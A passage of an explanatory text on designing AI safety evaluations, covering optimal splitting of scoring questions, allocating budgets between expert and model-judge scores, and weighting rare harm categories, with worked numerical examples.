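Optimizing the pairs matters more with longer questionnaires. Jang and colleagues prove that the optimal share of same-topic pairs approaches 100 percent as the number of questions per topic grows without limit. Judging from the table for eight columns, this is probably because same-topic pairs are best for estimating departures from the topic averages, and each new question adds a departure while the number of averages stays at two.

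The proof mistakenly describes the limiting criterion as increasing with the same-topic share, which would make same-topic pairs the worst choice. In the formula just above, the criterion decreases as the share rises, and the theorem is correct.

A second theorem gives the largest possible advantage over random pairs. With *ρ*₁ for the correlation within topics and *ρ*₂ for the correlation between them, the relative efficiency approaches

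[2/(1 − *ρ*₁²)] / [1/(1 − *ρ*₁²) + 1/(1 − *ρ*₂²)]

For correlations of 0.8 and 0.4, the limit is 1.40, so random pairs would need 40 percent more scores for the same precision. Halving the correlations to 0.4 and 0.2 lowers the limit to 1.07, which removes most of the benefit.

Weak correlations also reduce the gain from splitting. If the eight columns had correlations of 0.4 and 0.2, random pairs would lower the total from 64.0 to 59.0, and optimal pairs would lower it to 57.8. A reduction of 8 to 10 percent might not justify a more complicated analysis.

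Realistic questionnaires are also far from the limit. At correlations of 0.8 and 0.4, the relative efficiency is 1.04 with eight columns. It rises to 1.14 with two topics of eight questions and 1.16 with four topics of four. Jang and colleagues list 1.22 for two topics of twelve and 1.30 for six topics of four, but their formula gives 1.20 and 1.22 at the stated correlations.

If a planner follows the theorem all the way and gives every row a same-topic pair, the data contain no information about correlations between topics. The criterion doesn't reflect this loss because it includes only the means. A planner who also wants to know whether responses with dangerous instructions tend to violate privacy should set a minimum probability for every pair. With eight columns and 4,000 rows, the optimal design already gives each cross-topic pair about 78 rows, and moving toward equal probabilities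 worsens the criterion by at most 4 percent.

### Simulations

To check the formula, Jang and colleagues generated a population of 100,000 rows, drew 1,000 samples of 1,000 rows each and estimated the means by the EM algorithm. With eight columns, the simulated advantage of the optimal pairs was 1.045, matching the calculated value. With sixteen, it was 1.139 against a calculated 1.136. *Optimal planned missing data design for linear latent growth curve models* reports similar agreement for studies in which researchers measure the same people several times. A large-sample formula ranked the four best designs in the same order as simulation did. Planners can therefore usually compare designs by formula and simulate only the best few.

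The formula underestimates the error when there are few rows. Another simulation compared designs with the same 800 scores, at correlations of 0.8 and 0.2. The average squared error, in thousandths, was 9.9 for 100 complete rows, 7.2 for 400 random pairs and 6.5 for 400 optimal pairs. The formula gives about 6.6 for random pairs and 6.3 for optimal pairs. Most of the gap probably comes from estimating 36 variances and covariances from 400 rows, which adds error that the large-sample formula leaves out. The gap is larger for random pairs because each same-topic pair appears in only about 14 rows.

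This simulation also tested a plan that scored 50 rows completely and only the same two questions in every other row. It did worse than random pairs because repeating the same two questions left too little information about the rest. The error was 8.4 when the two questions came from different topics and 13.8 when they came from the same one.

In Jang and colleagues' second model, a score is zero with some probability and otherwise follows a skewed distribution, as spending on pets does. With eight columns, 20 percent zeros and 2,000 rows, the optimal pairs did no better than random ones. The ratio was 0.997 (standard error 0.028), while the formula predicted 1.098. At 3,000 rows it was 1.091. With sixteen columns and 2,000 rows, the simulated gain was larger than predicted, 1.21 instead of 1.14. The calculated advantage is evidently only a rough guide for skewed scores.

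### When the pilot may be wrong

The optimal design depends on correlations that nobody knows exactly. A design is called locally optimal when it is best for one set of correlation values, such as the pilot's estimates. Jang and colleagues consider two alternatives. A Bayesian design minimizes the average of the criterion over a range of possible values, weighted by how plausible each is. A minimax design minimizes the criterion's worst (largest) value over that range.

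Suppose a small pilot on the eight columns leaves two possibilities, equally likely: correlations of 0.8 and 0.4, or correlations of 0.4 and 0.2.

| Design | Same-topic share | Total if 0.8 and 0.4 | Total if 0.4 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 43% | 41.0 | 59.0 |
| Local, assuming 0.8 and 0.4 | 69% | 39.3 | 58.0 |
| Bayesian | 72% | 39.3 | 58.0 |
| Minimax | 86% | 40.1 | 57.8 |

The minimax design depends only on the weaker correlations, because they give the larger total under every reasonable design. It does 2 percent worse if the correlations turn out to be strong and only slightly better if they are weak. All three designs beat random pairs in both cases, so guessing the strength of the correlations wrong does little harm to the choice of pairs.

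It does much more harm to the budget. To reach a summed variance of 0.005, a planner who trusts the stronger correlations would buy about 7,900 scores, but the same design needs 11,600 if the weaker ones are true. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) makes the same point about using a model judge to predict human ratings, where a pilot that overstates the correlation makes the planner buy too few human reviews.

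Errors in the pilot's means are harmless under the normal model, which uses only variances and correlations to choose the design. Jang and colleagues shifted half the pilot's means up by 0.2 and half down, and the optimal pairs kept their advantage. (With yes-or-no scores the variance depends on the mean, so this protection disappears.)

The pet survey is their only test on real answers. They used 4,000 households as a pilot and gave two of the 12 spending questions to each of the other 4,147. The method then had to estimate the means for all 8,147 households. They divided the data into pilot and main survey ten times and ran each division 1,000 times. The summed squared errors were:

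| Design | Summed squared error | Reduction from random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 363.1 | |
| Local | 323.6 | 11% |
| Minimax | 329.8 | 9% |
| Bayesian | 344.9 | 5% |

An 11 percent reduction is worth having if the design costs nothing extra. But the pilot had 4,000 complete rows, far more than most safety teams could afford, and it came from the same survey in the same year, so its correlations were very unlikely to be out of date. Jang and colleagues didn't include complete questionnaires in this comparison, so it doesn't measure how much splitting itself would save.

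The Bayesian design did worse than minimax in the pet survey, which is odd because Jang and colleagues had found it close to the local design and more stable than minimax in simulations. They recommend it when the correlations are unknown. In the survey, it averaged over a very narrow range of values, as if the pilot's 4,000 households had left almost no doubt about the correlations. Averaging over such a narrow range should give nearly the local design, so the worse result may come from an imperfect numerical search rather than from the Bayesian approach. One survey isn't enough to choose between the Bayesian and minimax methods.

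### Units, and other things to minimize

The pet survey also shows a weakness of A-optimality, its sensitivity to the scale of each question. A household's yearly vet bills can be much larger than the price of boarding a dog for one day, and can vary much more, so they can dominate an unweighted sum of variances. In a safety evaluation, changing one question's scale from 0–10 to 0–100 would multiply its variance by 100 and let it dominate the design. The planner should first put all questions on a common scale or choose weights deliberately.

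D-optimality avoids this problem because changing the units multiplies every design's determinant by the same factor. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) works out both criteria for choosing which pairs of AI systems' responses to have labelled, a related problem. It uses A-optimality as the main rule because small individual variances give a short confidence interval for each system's score. It offers D-optimality for readers who care about all the scores jointly. The D-optimal rule takes repeated calculation, which can start from the A-optimal solution.

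*Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) extends this kind of allocation to whole blocks of questions. According to the paper, leaving out the covariances between one respondent's answers would understate the variance. A safety team would likewise understate the variance if it treated two questions about one item as if they came from separate items.

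In marketing research, *Split Questionnaire Survey Design for Massive Surveys* (Adiguzel and Wedel, 2008) instead chooses the split that loses the least information compared with asking every question. It measures this loss with the Kullback–Leibler distance, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. A modified Fedorov algorithm searches for the split by exchanging parts of a design to improve it. The method also starts from a pilot, but its statistical model accepts rankings and categories as well as continuous answers. The method can split a questionnaire by whole blocks or by choosing questions within each block.

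The Kullback–Leibler distance takes into account the full distribution of the answers, so it suits a study that will examine relationships between questions as well as averages. It is harder to interpret than a sum of variances, and it becomes very slow to calculate with many categorical questions. A-optimality is more direct for a safety team that wants eight failure rates and their standard errors. Before buying any scores, the team can also check whether the optimization is worth doing by comparing the optimal sum of variances with the sum for random pairs.

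## Allocating a budget when scores differ in cost

In the invented 2,000-item study at the start, an expert's score cost $3 and a model judge's cost one cent. The equal-cost method assumes both cost the same, so a planner can't use it to decide how many of each to buy. When prices are included, the planner chooses how many rows get each pattern, rather than only the patterns' probabilities, and limits the total cost.

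Survey statisticians worked out how to allocate a budget across questions with different costs before model judges existed. As Jang and colleagues note, Chipperfield and Steel chose the number of respondents for each pattern either to minimize a variance at a fixed cost or to minimize the cost at a fixed variance. In *Design and estimation for split questionnaire surveys*, Chipperfield and Steel (2009) simulated a survey with four questions and found that splitting can bring significant gains, whose size depends on the cost function, the restrictions on the design and the covariances. Li, Qi and colleagues (2023), in the *Journal of Official Statistics*, took the second approach, minimizing a quadratic cost function while requiring each mean to reach a set precision.

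### A test for the best design

Let *c*ⱼ be the cost of one row with pattern *j*, *n*ⱼ the number of such rows, and *M*ⱼ the information that one of them adds (the table *T*ⱼ′*S*ⱼ⁻¹*T*ⱼ of the equal-cost method). The total information is *M* = Σⱼ *n*ⱼ*M*ⱼ. With a budget *B*, the problem is to

minimize tr(*W M*⁻¹) subject to Σⱼ *n*ⱼ*c*ⱼ ≤ *B*

The table *W* has a weight for each column on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Equal weights give the plain sum of the variances. A planner who wants only the expert's means gives the expert's columns a weight of 1 and the model judge's columns a weight of 0. The judge's scores are then worth buying only if they make the expert's means more precise.

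Suppose the planner adds a very small number of rows with pattern *j*. The criterion falls by tr(*M*⁻¹*W M*⁻¹*M*ⱼ) per row, and dividing by *c*ⱼ gives the reduction per dollar. If one pattern gives a larger reduction per dollar than another that is in use, moving some money from the second to the first lowers the criterion. In the best design, all patterns in use give the same reduction per dollar, and no unused pattern gives more.

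To find that common value, multiply each pattern's reduction per dollar by the money spent on it and add up. The reductions sum to tr(*M*⁻¹*W M*⁻¹*M*), which is just tr(*W M*⁻¹), and the money sums to *B*. The common value must be their quotient, so a design is optimal if every pattern satisfies

tr(*M*⁻¹*W M*⁻¹*M*ⱼ) / *c*ⱼ ≤ tr(*W M*⁻¹) / *B*

with equality for the patterns in use. Because the criterion is convex, a design that passes this test is the best one overall.

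A pattern's ratio is the left side divided by the right side. The largest ratio also limits how much any other design with the same budget could improve on this one. If it is 1.03, no such design can lower the criterion by more than 3 percent.

The ratios lead to a simple search:

1. List the allowed patterns with their costs, and divide the budget evenly among them.
2. Convert the money into rows, then calculate *M* and every pattern's ratio.
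3. Multiply the money on each pattern by the square root of its ratio, and rescale the amounts so that they add up to *B*.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no ratio exceeds 1.01.
5. Round to whole rows and check the bill again.

With uncorrelated columns, the planner can do without the search. One more score in column *k*, which has standard deviation *σ*ₖ, then lowers the sum of the variances by *σ*ₖ²/*n*ₖ². Setting *σ*ₖ²/(*n*ₖ²*c*ₖ) equal for all columns gives

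*n*ₖ proportional to *σ*ₖ/√*c*ₖ

Suppose one question needs a doctor at $9 a score and another needs a trained annotator at $1, each score has variance *σ*², and the budget is $1,200. Under the rule, we buy 100 scores from the doctor and 300 from the annotator, and the variances of the two mean scores add up to 0.0133*σ*². Buying 120 scores from each gives 0.0167*σ*², which is 25 percent higher. Spending $600 on each buys about 67 doctor scores and 600 annotator scores, and gives the same 0.0167*σ*².

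The search can run into numerical trouble when the best plan drops a judge, because that judge's column then has no scores and *M* has no inverse. Earlier software added a small number to the diagonal of *M*, but too large a number leads to oversampling and too small a one leaves the calculation unstable. Croci, Willcox and Wright (2023), in *Multi-output multilevel best linear unbiased estimators via semidefinite programming*, worked on the same problem in engineering, where a detailed simulation corresponds to the expert and rougher, faster simulations correspond to the model judges. They rewrote it as a semidefinite program, a standard type of convex optimization, which avoids the inverse and handles several means at once. *Asymptotic Analysis of Multilevel Best Linear Unbiased Estimators* (2020) had already posed the same allocation problem for a single weighted combination of means.

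The number of possible patterns grows rapidly with the number of columns, and more than 20 columns allow over a million. In the earlier engineering work, limiting patterns to five columns lost little accuracy or efficiency, so a safety team with many questions can probably do the same.

### The cost of reading an item

An expert has to read the response before answering any questions about it, so the first answer takes longer than the second. If reading takes two minutes and each answer takes one, a row with two answers takes four minutes and a row with eight takes ten. The budgeted criterion can handle this because each pattern has its own cost, which needn't be the sum of the costs of its scores.

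The eight-column example from the equal-cost section shows how much this changes the design. The table gives the summed variance multiplied by the budget in answers, so lower is better.

| Cost of reading, in answers | Random pairs | Best pairs | Random sets of four | Random sets of six | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41.0 | 39.3 | 42.6 | 52.4 | 64.0 |
| 1 | 61.6 | 58.9 | 53.3 | 61.1 | 72.0 |
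| 2 | 82.1 | 78.6 | 63.9 | 69.9 | 80.0 |
| 5 | 143.6 | 137.5 | 95.9 | 96.1 | 104.0 |
| 10 | 246.2 | 235.7 | 149.2 | 139.7 | 144.0 |

Full questionnaires beat random pairs once reading costs more than about 1.8 times as much as an answer, and they beat the best pairs above about 2.1 times. Sets of four overtake the best pairs when reading costs about 0.4 times as much as an answer, and they stay ahead of full questionnaires until it costs about 8 times as much. A planner who compared only pairs with full questionnaires would therefore switch to full questionnaires while sets of four were still better.

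If reading takes as long as two answers, no mixture of the 255 patterns can improve on random sets of four questions by more than about 3 percent. The optimality test on those random sets gives its highest ratio, 1.03, to pairs with one question from each topic. Measuring how long experts take to read is likely to help more than refining the patterns.

A second expert must read the response again, so reading is paid for once per evaluator, not once per item. Model judges can share some of their cost. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) treats one model stopped after 125, 250, 375 or 500 words of reasoning as four judges. Once the model has written the longest chain of reasoning, the shorter versions add almost no cost.

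### One expert and one model judge

Suppose the model judge scores *N* items and the expert scores a random *n* of them. The expert's score costs *c*ₕ and the judge's costs *c*ᵍ. If *r* is the correlation between their scores, the variance of the expert's estimated mean is about

*σ*² × [(1 − *r*²)/*n* + *r*²/*N*]

as with any two correlated columns. This looks like the sum of the variances of two uncorrelated columns, one with variance *σ*²(1 − *r*²) and the other with variance *σ*²*r*². The rule for uncorrelated columns therefore gives the best share of items for the expert:

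*n*/*N* = √[ (1 − *r*²)/*r*² × *c*ᵍ/*c*ₕ ]

The smallest possible variance is *σ*² × [√((1 − *r*²)*c*ₕ) + *r*√*c*ᵍ]² / *B*. The table applies these formulas to an expert at $10 a score, a judge at $0.10 and a budget of $2,000.

| | *r* = 0.8 | *r* = 0.4 | Expert alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of items the expert scores | 7.5% | 22.9% | 100% |
| Expert scores | 176 | 192 | 200 |
| Judge scores | 2,353 | 836 | 0 |
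| Variance, in units of *σ*² | 0.00231 | 0.00457 | 0.00500 |
| Expert scores that would do as well alone | 432 | 219 | 200 |

At a correlation of 0.8, adding the judge more than doubles the precision the budget buys. At 0.4 the gain is only 9 percent, even though a judge score costs a hundredth as much as an expert score. Most of the budget still goes to the expert in both cases, because even thousands of judge scores can't remove the variance they don't predict.

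At *r* = 0.8, a row that only the expert scores has a ratio of 0.46 in the optimality test, so it adds less than half as much precision per dollar as the patterns in use. The judge should therefore score every item that the expert scores.

A judge that is too weak isn't worth using even at a low price. Even with the best split of the budget, adding the judge gives a lower variance than using the expert alone only if *r* exceeds 2√*k*/(1 + *k*), where *k* is the price ratio *c*ᵍ/*c*ₕ. This threshold is about 0.2 when the judge costs $0.10 and the expert costs $10, and 0.8 when the judge costs a quarter as much as the expert.

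Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, reached the same share by a different route. Their Proposition 1 uses the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared gap between the judge's score and the expert's:

expert share = √[ *c*ᵍ/*c*ₕ × MSE/(variance of the expert's scores − MSE) ]

If the analyst first rescales the judge's scores with the best-fitting straight line, the MSE equals (1 − *r*²) times the variance of the expert's scores, and the two formulas agree. Without rescaling, the MSE can be larger. Suppose the expert's scores have a variance of 1, the correlation is 0.8 and the judge is half a point too harsh on every item. The MSE rises from 0.36 to 0.61, which raises the calculated expert share from 7.5 to 12.5 percent. A constant error like this is easy to remove, so the analyst should calibrate the judge before calculating the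 share.

Proposition 1 assumes that the judge scores every item. Its allocation therefore still spends part of the budget on judge scores when the correlation is between 0.1 and 0.2 in the example, where using the expert alone would be better, but the loss is at most 1 percent.

Pattnayak and Chowdhuri's study of safety in South Asian languages can serve as a rough example. If the mistakes in their check of 400 responses were typical, GPT-4o's unsafe labels had a correlation of about 0.64 with the corrected ones. People labeled 5 percent of the responses. By the formula, this is the right share if a human label costs about 560 times as much as a GPT-4o label. At a price ratio of 100, the best share would be about 12 percent. (This is for the overall unsafe rate only, since rates for single languages or categories need their own calculation.)

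### Choosing among several judges

With more than one judge, the planner must also decide which judges to use on which items. Cowen-Breen and colleagues apply the budgeted criterion to a single target, such as the expert's mean or the difference between two means. They solve the resulting problem as a second-order cone program, another standard type of convex optimization. They prove that, when the covariances are known, no estimator within the budget has a smaller worst-case error than theirs.

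They tested the method with 250 labeled examples in three settings: preferences between two chatbots, errors in mathematical proofs, and facts in biographies. Its error was lower than that of the alternatives at every budget. In the chatbot comparison, the expensive judge (Gemini 2.5 Pro without reasoning) correlated no better with human preferences than the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash, so using the expensive judge alone was never the best choice.

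Cheap judges did best at small budgets, and expensive ones became useful as the budget grew. This may seem to contradict the budgeted criterion, in which doubling the budget simply doubles every *n*ⱼ. The difference is that the 250 labels were fixed in advance and the budget paid only for judge scores. Suppose a team has 250 expert scores and can choose between a judge with a correlation of 0.6 at 1 cent and one with 0.8 at 10 cents:

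| Budget for judge scores | Variance with the cheap judge | Variance with the expensive judge |
|---|---|---|
| $30 | 0.0027*σ*² | 0.0036*σ*² |
| $300 | 0.0026*σ*² | 0.0017*σ*² |

The better judge can score only 300 items with $30 but 3,000 with $300, and at the larger budget its higher correlation matters more than its price. A team that can still buy expert scores should instead optimize its spending on expert and judge scores together.

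*Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) also includes labels in the budget, and chooses between a cheap and an expensive predictor based on how much money is available. In one synthetic and three healthcare monitoring tasks, an expensive predictor could leave too little money for labels when the budget was small. The budget at which the expensive predictor becomes worthwhile isn't known in advance, but the method is meant to switch at the right point and do no worse than the better of the two predictors used alone.

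Using the same labels to plan the study and to calculate the result can cause a small bias. In the biography test, Cowen-Breen and colleagues' 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value about 1 percentage point less often than they should have at large budgets. This shortfall didn't occur when the number of labels grew in proportion to the budget. These calculations also treat the judges' covariances as known, and a panel of judges with shared errors needs more care than a single judge.

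### Sending the expert to the difficult items

So far the expert has scored a simple random sample of items. If a judge handles plain refusals well but often misreads fiction or sarcasm, an expert's score on a story is more informative than one on a refusal. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore let the probability that an item gets an expert score vary by item.

In their Proposition 2, the probability that the expert scores an item is proportional to √*u*, where *u* is the judge's expected squared error on that kind of item. When uncertainty is above a cutoff, the expert scores every item. No formula gives this cutoff, but a computer can search for it over a grid of values.

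In the earlier example, the correlation is 0.8, the variance is 1, and the judge's average squared error is 0.36. If half the items are easy, with an average squared error of 0.04, and half are difficult, with 0.68, the expert should score 2.5 percent of the easy items and 10.3 percent of the difficult ones. For the same $2,000, the variance of the estimate falls by 24 percent, from 0.00231 to 0.00175. The budget covers 173 expert scores, about as many as before, but 139 of them are now on difficult items.

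An ordinary average of the expert's scores would now give difficult items too much influence. The estimator corrects for this by adding up a contribution from each item:

judge's score + (expert's score − judge's score) / probability of an expert score

The second term counts only if the expert scored the item. Suppose the judge gives an item 0.1, the expert would give it 1, and the probability of an expert score is 0.25. The item contributes 0.1 + 0.9/0.25 = 3.7 a quarter of the time and 0.1 otherwise, so its average contribution is 0.25 × 3.7 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 1, the expert's score. The estimator is therefore unbiased however poor the judge is, as long as every item has some chance of an expert score and the planner records that chance.

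Low probabilities of expert review can still make the estimate very unstable. For example, the judge may confidently give a dangerous response a 0 when the expert has only a 1 percent chance of seeing it. That response adds 100 to the total if the expert sees it and nothing otherwise. A safety team can limit such jumps by setting a minimum probability for every item, though this lowers the calculated efficiency.

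The first experiments by Angelopoulos and colleagues used simulated data, where they knew *u* exactly. The item-dependent rule helped most when the judge was accurate on average, its errors varied a lot between items, and its scores were cheap. When errors were equally likely on every item, the rule did no better than a fixed share.

In a test on real data, they estimated how often GPT-4 answered people's questions better than Claude 2.1, both models from 2023. The expensive evaluator was the majority of ten verdicts from Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the cheap one was a small Gemma model trained to predict those verdicts. With settings taken from comparisons of other models, the item-dependent rule reached a typical error of 0.05 with about 40 percent of the budget that the expensive evaluator alone would have needed. Because both evaluators were AI models, the small one may have been unusually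 good at predicting the large one's verdicts.

Another test used human labels of whether an answer was correct and supported by its source. The team labeled the first 200 examples to estimate the settings. The fixed share and the item-dependent rule both improved on human labels alone and performed about equally well. This was partly because the cheap model's stated uncertainty didn't predict its errors well enough, since a rule based on perfect knowledge of those errors often did much better. A fixed share doesn't require such knowledge, so it is a sensible default until a pilot shows that a team can predict its judge's errors.

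### How many human reviews a study needs

Researchers often start from a precision target rather than a budget. In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, Jane Paik Kim asks how many human reviews, combined with a model's scores, are needed to match the precision of *n*\* human reviews alone. In her design, the model scores all *N* items, and people then review a random sample.

She analyzes the results with a doubly robust estimator, which combines two ways of handling missing human scores. The first predicts them from the model's scores, which can bias the result if the prediction formula is wrong. The second divides each human score by its probability of selection, which is valid if the probabilities are right but ignores the model's scores. The combined estimator predicts every score, then corrects the average with the weighted prediction errors on the reviewed items. It is valid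 if either the prediction formula or the probabilities are right. Since the planner sets the probabilities, a poor model makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. This guarantee fails if reviewers skip items, because that changes the probabilities. The estimator of Angelopoulos and colleagues has the same form, with the judge's own score as the prediction.

However many items the model scores, the number of human reviews can't fall below *n*\*(1 − *r*²). Take a target of *n*\* = 200 and a squared correlation of 0.7, for which the minimum is 60. Kim's formula allows many combinations, and adding the earlier prices shows which is cheapest:

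| Model scores | Human reviews | Cost at $0.10 and $10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | $2,000 |
| 400 | 92 | $963 |
| 1,056 | 69 | $797 |
| 2,000 | 65 | $845 |

Increasing the number of model scores from 1,056 to 2,000 saves only four or five human reviews, which cost less than the extra model scores. If the squared correlation were 0.1, the study would need at least 180 human reviews, and the model would hardly be worth setting up.

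Kim also considers different review rates for different groups of items. With 500 items in a group where the squared correlation is 0.8 and 500 in a group where it is 0.3, the best plan is to review 33 items from the first group and 61 from the second. A single rate for both groups would need about 101 reviews instead of 94. The largest saving among the combinations she tried was 12.9 percent, with squared correlations of 0.8 and 0.1. With 0.6 and 0.3, the saving was barely 2 percent.

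The saving can exceed 12.9 percent. It was about twice that in the example with easy and difficult items, where the judge's squared error was 17 times as large on one half as on the other, compared with only 4.5 times in Kim's most uneven case. A team should probably use separate rates only if a pilot finds very large differences, since poor estimates of the correlations could easily cancel a saving of a few percent.

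### Which question to pay for

Questions about the same item can differ in value as well as cost. *The RAT* (von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues, 2026) studies AI systems that search for documents and use them to answer a question. The goal was to estimate how often a system answers correctly and how often it follows the intended policy, which is to answer correctly if the search found everything it needed and otherwise decline to answer.

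The researchers started with 100 fully labeled examples and added between 60 and 500 more. For the extra examples, they bought labels for the search result, the answer, or both. A simple text match showed at no cost whether the system had declined. They repeated the procedure 500 times with two systems, using the language models Qwen and Apertus.

Search labels were better for estimating how often a system follows the policy, and answer labels were better for estimating how often it is correct. If the search failed, it is already clear whether the system should have declined, so the answer needs checking only if the search succeeded and the system responded. Safety labels can have the same structure. If a failure means that a request was harmful and the system complied, a label showing that the request was harmless is enough to rule out a failure.

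For policy adherence with Qwen, a search label alone carried 66 percent of the information of both labels, and an answer label alone carried 29 percent. With Apertus, the figures were 58 and 41 percent. Von Däniken and colleagues recommend buying both labels when the target isn't yet fixed, but their comparison gave each strategy the same number of examples, so buying both meant paying for twice as many labels. If every label costs the same and reading the examples is free, search labels alone give more information per dollar for both systems. Buying both becomes better once reading an example costs about 0.9 times as much as a label for Qwen, or 0.4 times as much for Apertus. These thresholds are approximate because information about one example isn't the same as the variance of a mean.

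The same study shows that a weak judge can add little. The researchers added 5,000 examples labeled only by GPT-4o-mini to 200 human-labeled examples for Apertus. The judge accepted 88 percent of the correct answers but also 43 percent of the wrong ones. The extra labels narrowed the 95 percent interval for the share of correct answers by 8 percent, from 0.125 to 0.115, and hardly changed the average error.

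The formula for one expert and one judge predicts almost exactly this result. With about 30 percent of the answers correct, the judge's error rates imply a correlation of 0.42 with the human labels. At that correlation, adding 5,000 judge labels to 200 human ones should narrow the interval by about 9 percent. A small pilot could have shown that the extra labels would add little precision.

### A limit on what a judge can save

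Every saving in this section depends on the judge's correlation with the expert, *r*. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) studied yes-or-no scores with a judge that can score as many items as the team likes. They proved that even the best unbiased method makes each expert score worth at most 1/(1 − *r*²) expert scores used without the judge.

They then assumed that the judge agrees with the expert at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated system succeeds. Under this assumption, *r*² can't exceed 0.5, so the judge can at best halve the number of expert scores needed. The assumption fits tasks where judging an answer is about as hard as producing one. For example, if a new system answers 90 percent of test questions correctly and the judge knows only 85 percent of the answers, the judge can't save more than half the expert scores.

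In a safety evaluation, success means giving a safe response, and the condition is easy to meet. Suppose a system is safe on 98 percent of items and the judge agrees with the expert on 97 percent. The judge makes more mistakes than the system has failures, so the limit applies despite the high agreement. Even at the limit, the saving in money is smaller than the saving in labels. With *r*² = 0.5 and prices of $10 for the expert and $0.10 for the judge, the best design costs 60 percent as much as using experts alone.

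The limit rises from two to eight with a more accurate judge that makes only a quarter as many mistakes as the system has failures. If the system fails on 2 percent of items, such a judge can be wrong on at most 0.5 percent.

High agreement also doesn't guarantee any saving. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge's scores can fail to improve the estimate at any agreement rate from 50 percent to just under 100. If most responses are safe, a judge that labels nearly everything safe will agree with the expert most of the time, even if it can't tell safe responses from unsafe ones. A pilot report should therefore give the correlation, or the rates of both kinds of error, along with the agreement rate.

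In experiments on a multiple-choice knowledge test and a set of chatbot comparisons, the possible savings were almost always below a factor of two. With yes-or-no scores, the one exception was strong models judging the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting a judge give probabilities instead of fixed verdicts raised the savings, in one case slightly above two, but not when it judged a stronger system. Those models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer judges' scores may correlate better with experts' scores, but the limit depends only on how the judge's errors compare with the system's failures.

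A judge can fall well short of the limit even when the condition doesn't apply. In Pattnayak and Chowdhuri's check, GPT-4o made about half as many mistakes as there were unsafe responses, so the limit would be nearly four. But GPT-4o's estimated correlation of 0.64 makes each human label worth only about 1.7.

Dorner and colleagues see more room for savings where judging is much easier than doing the task, or where plenty of data is available to train a specialized evaluator. Checking whether a response contains a working recipe for a known poison may be such a task, because the judge can compare it with a reference. Deciding whether a long conversation encouraged someone to harm themselves probably isn't, so a planner should expect to spend most of the budget on experts in that case.

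## Setting the weights when harms are rare and scores are yes or no

Putting graded scores on a common scale helps keep one question from dominating the sum of variances. Yes-or-no scores already share a scale (0 or 1), but their variances still depend on how often the answer is yes. At a failure rate of *p*, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when *p* is 50 percent and about 0.001 when *p* is 0.1 percent.

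The worst harms are often the rarest, so minimizing a plain sum of variances can neglect the failures a safety team most wants to know about. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) points out that harmful outputs can be rare for each prompt and still occur once a system is in wide use. At a million responses a day, a failure rate of 0.1 percent means 1,000 failures a day.

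### Three harm categories and 1,000 scores

Suppose each item belongs to one of three harm categories, with failure rates of 0.1, 10 and 50 percent. Every expert score costs the same, and the budget covers 1,000 scores. The categories share no items, so the rule for uncorrelated columns applies. The plain A-optimal design therefore allocates scores in proportion to each category's standard deviation. The table compares that design with some alternatives.

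| What the design minimizes | Scores at 0.1% | Scores at 10% | Scores at 50% | Upper bound for the rarest category if no failures turn up | Standard error for the 50% category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of variances | 38 | 361 | 601 | 7.6% | 2.0 points |
| Sum of variance ÷ rate | 377 | 357 | 266 | 0.79% | 3.1 points |
| Sum of variance ÷ rate² | 888 | 84 | 28 | 0.34% | 9.4 points |
| Largest variance | 3 | 264 | 733 | 63% | 1.8 points |
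| Largest variance ÷ rate² | 990 | 9 | 1 | 0.30% | 50 points |
| Determinant (D-optimality) | 333 | 333 | 333 | 0.90% | 2.7 points |

The upper bound is the failure rate at which a sample of that size would have a 5 percent chance of containing no failures. For more than about 30 scores, it is close to 3 divided by the number of scores. Under plain A-optimality, the team would most likely find no failures in the rarest category and could rule out only rates above 7.6 percent, 76 times the true rate.

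Dividing each variance by the squared rate minimizes the sum of squared relative errors, so missing a rate of 0.1 percent by 0.05 percentage points counts as much as missing a rate of 50 percent by 25 percentage points. Jang and colleagues suggest a weight of 1 divided by the mean for this purpose, but squared relative error requires 1 divided by the squared mean. Their weight gives the design in the table's second row, a compromise between absolute and relative error.

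Criteria based on the worst category are even more sensitive to scale. *On weighted optimality of experimental designs* (2016) shows that weighted A-optimality concerns the average weighted variance, while weighted E-optimality concerns the largest. In this example, minimizing the largest variance leaves only three scores for the rarest category, and minimizing the largest relative variance leaves only one for the most common. A team that wants to protect its worst-measured category still has to decide whether "worst" refers to variance or relative variance.

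D-optimality gives each category a third of the scores, whatever the failure rates or weights. A-optimality also gives equal thirds if the planner removes the scale by dividing each variance by the smallest one that the whole budget could achieve for that category. Dette (1997) developed this standardization approach in *Designing experiments with respect to 'standardized' optimality criteria*. Equal thirds are a reasonable default, but they ignore severity as well as scale.

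### Weights that express severity

A planner can derive the weights from the harm that failures cause. Let *h* be the harm done by one failure in a category, and *p* the category's failure rate. If the categories are equally common in use, the total harm is proportional to the sum of *h* × *p* over the categories, and the variance of its estimate is proportional to the sum of *h*² × the variance of the estimate of *p*. Each category's weight is therefore *h*². If the categories aren't equally common, the planner multiplies *h* by the category's share of use before squaring.

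If a failure in the rarest category is 100 times as harmful as a failure in either of the others, its weight is 10,000. The best design then has 798 scores in the rarest category, 76 in the middle one and 126 in the most common. If the scores in the rarest category included no failures, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 0.37 percent. The standard error for the most common category would be 4.5 percentage points.

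Minimizing relative error gives the same design as treating a failure in the rarest category as 500 times as harmful as one in the most common category, only because it is 500 times as rare. Some rare failures are trivial, so severity is a better basis for the weights than rarity. *Pseudo-Bayesian Optimal Designs for Fitting Fractional Polynomial Response Surface Models* (2025) bases the weights on earlier guesses at the parameters and describes weighting as partly compensating for A-optimality's dependence on scale.

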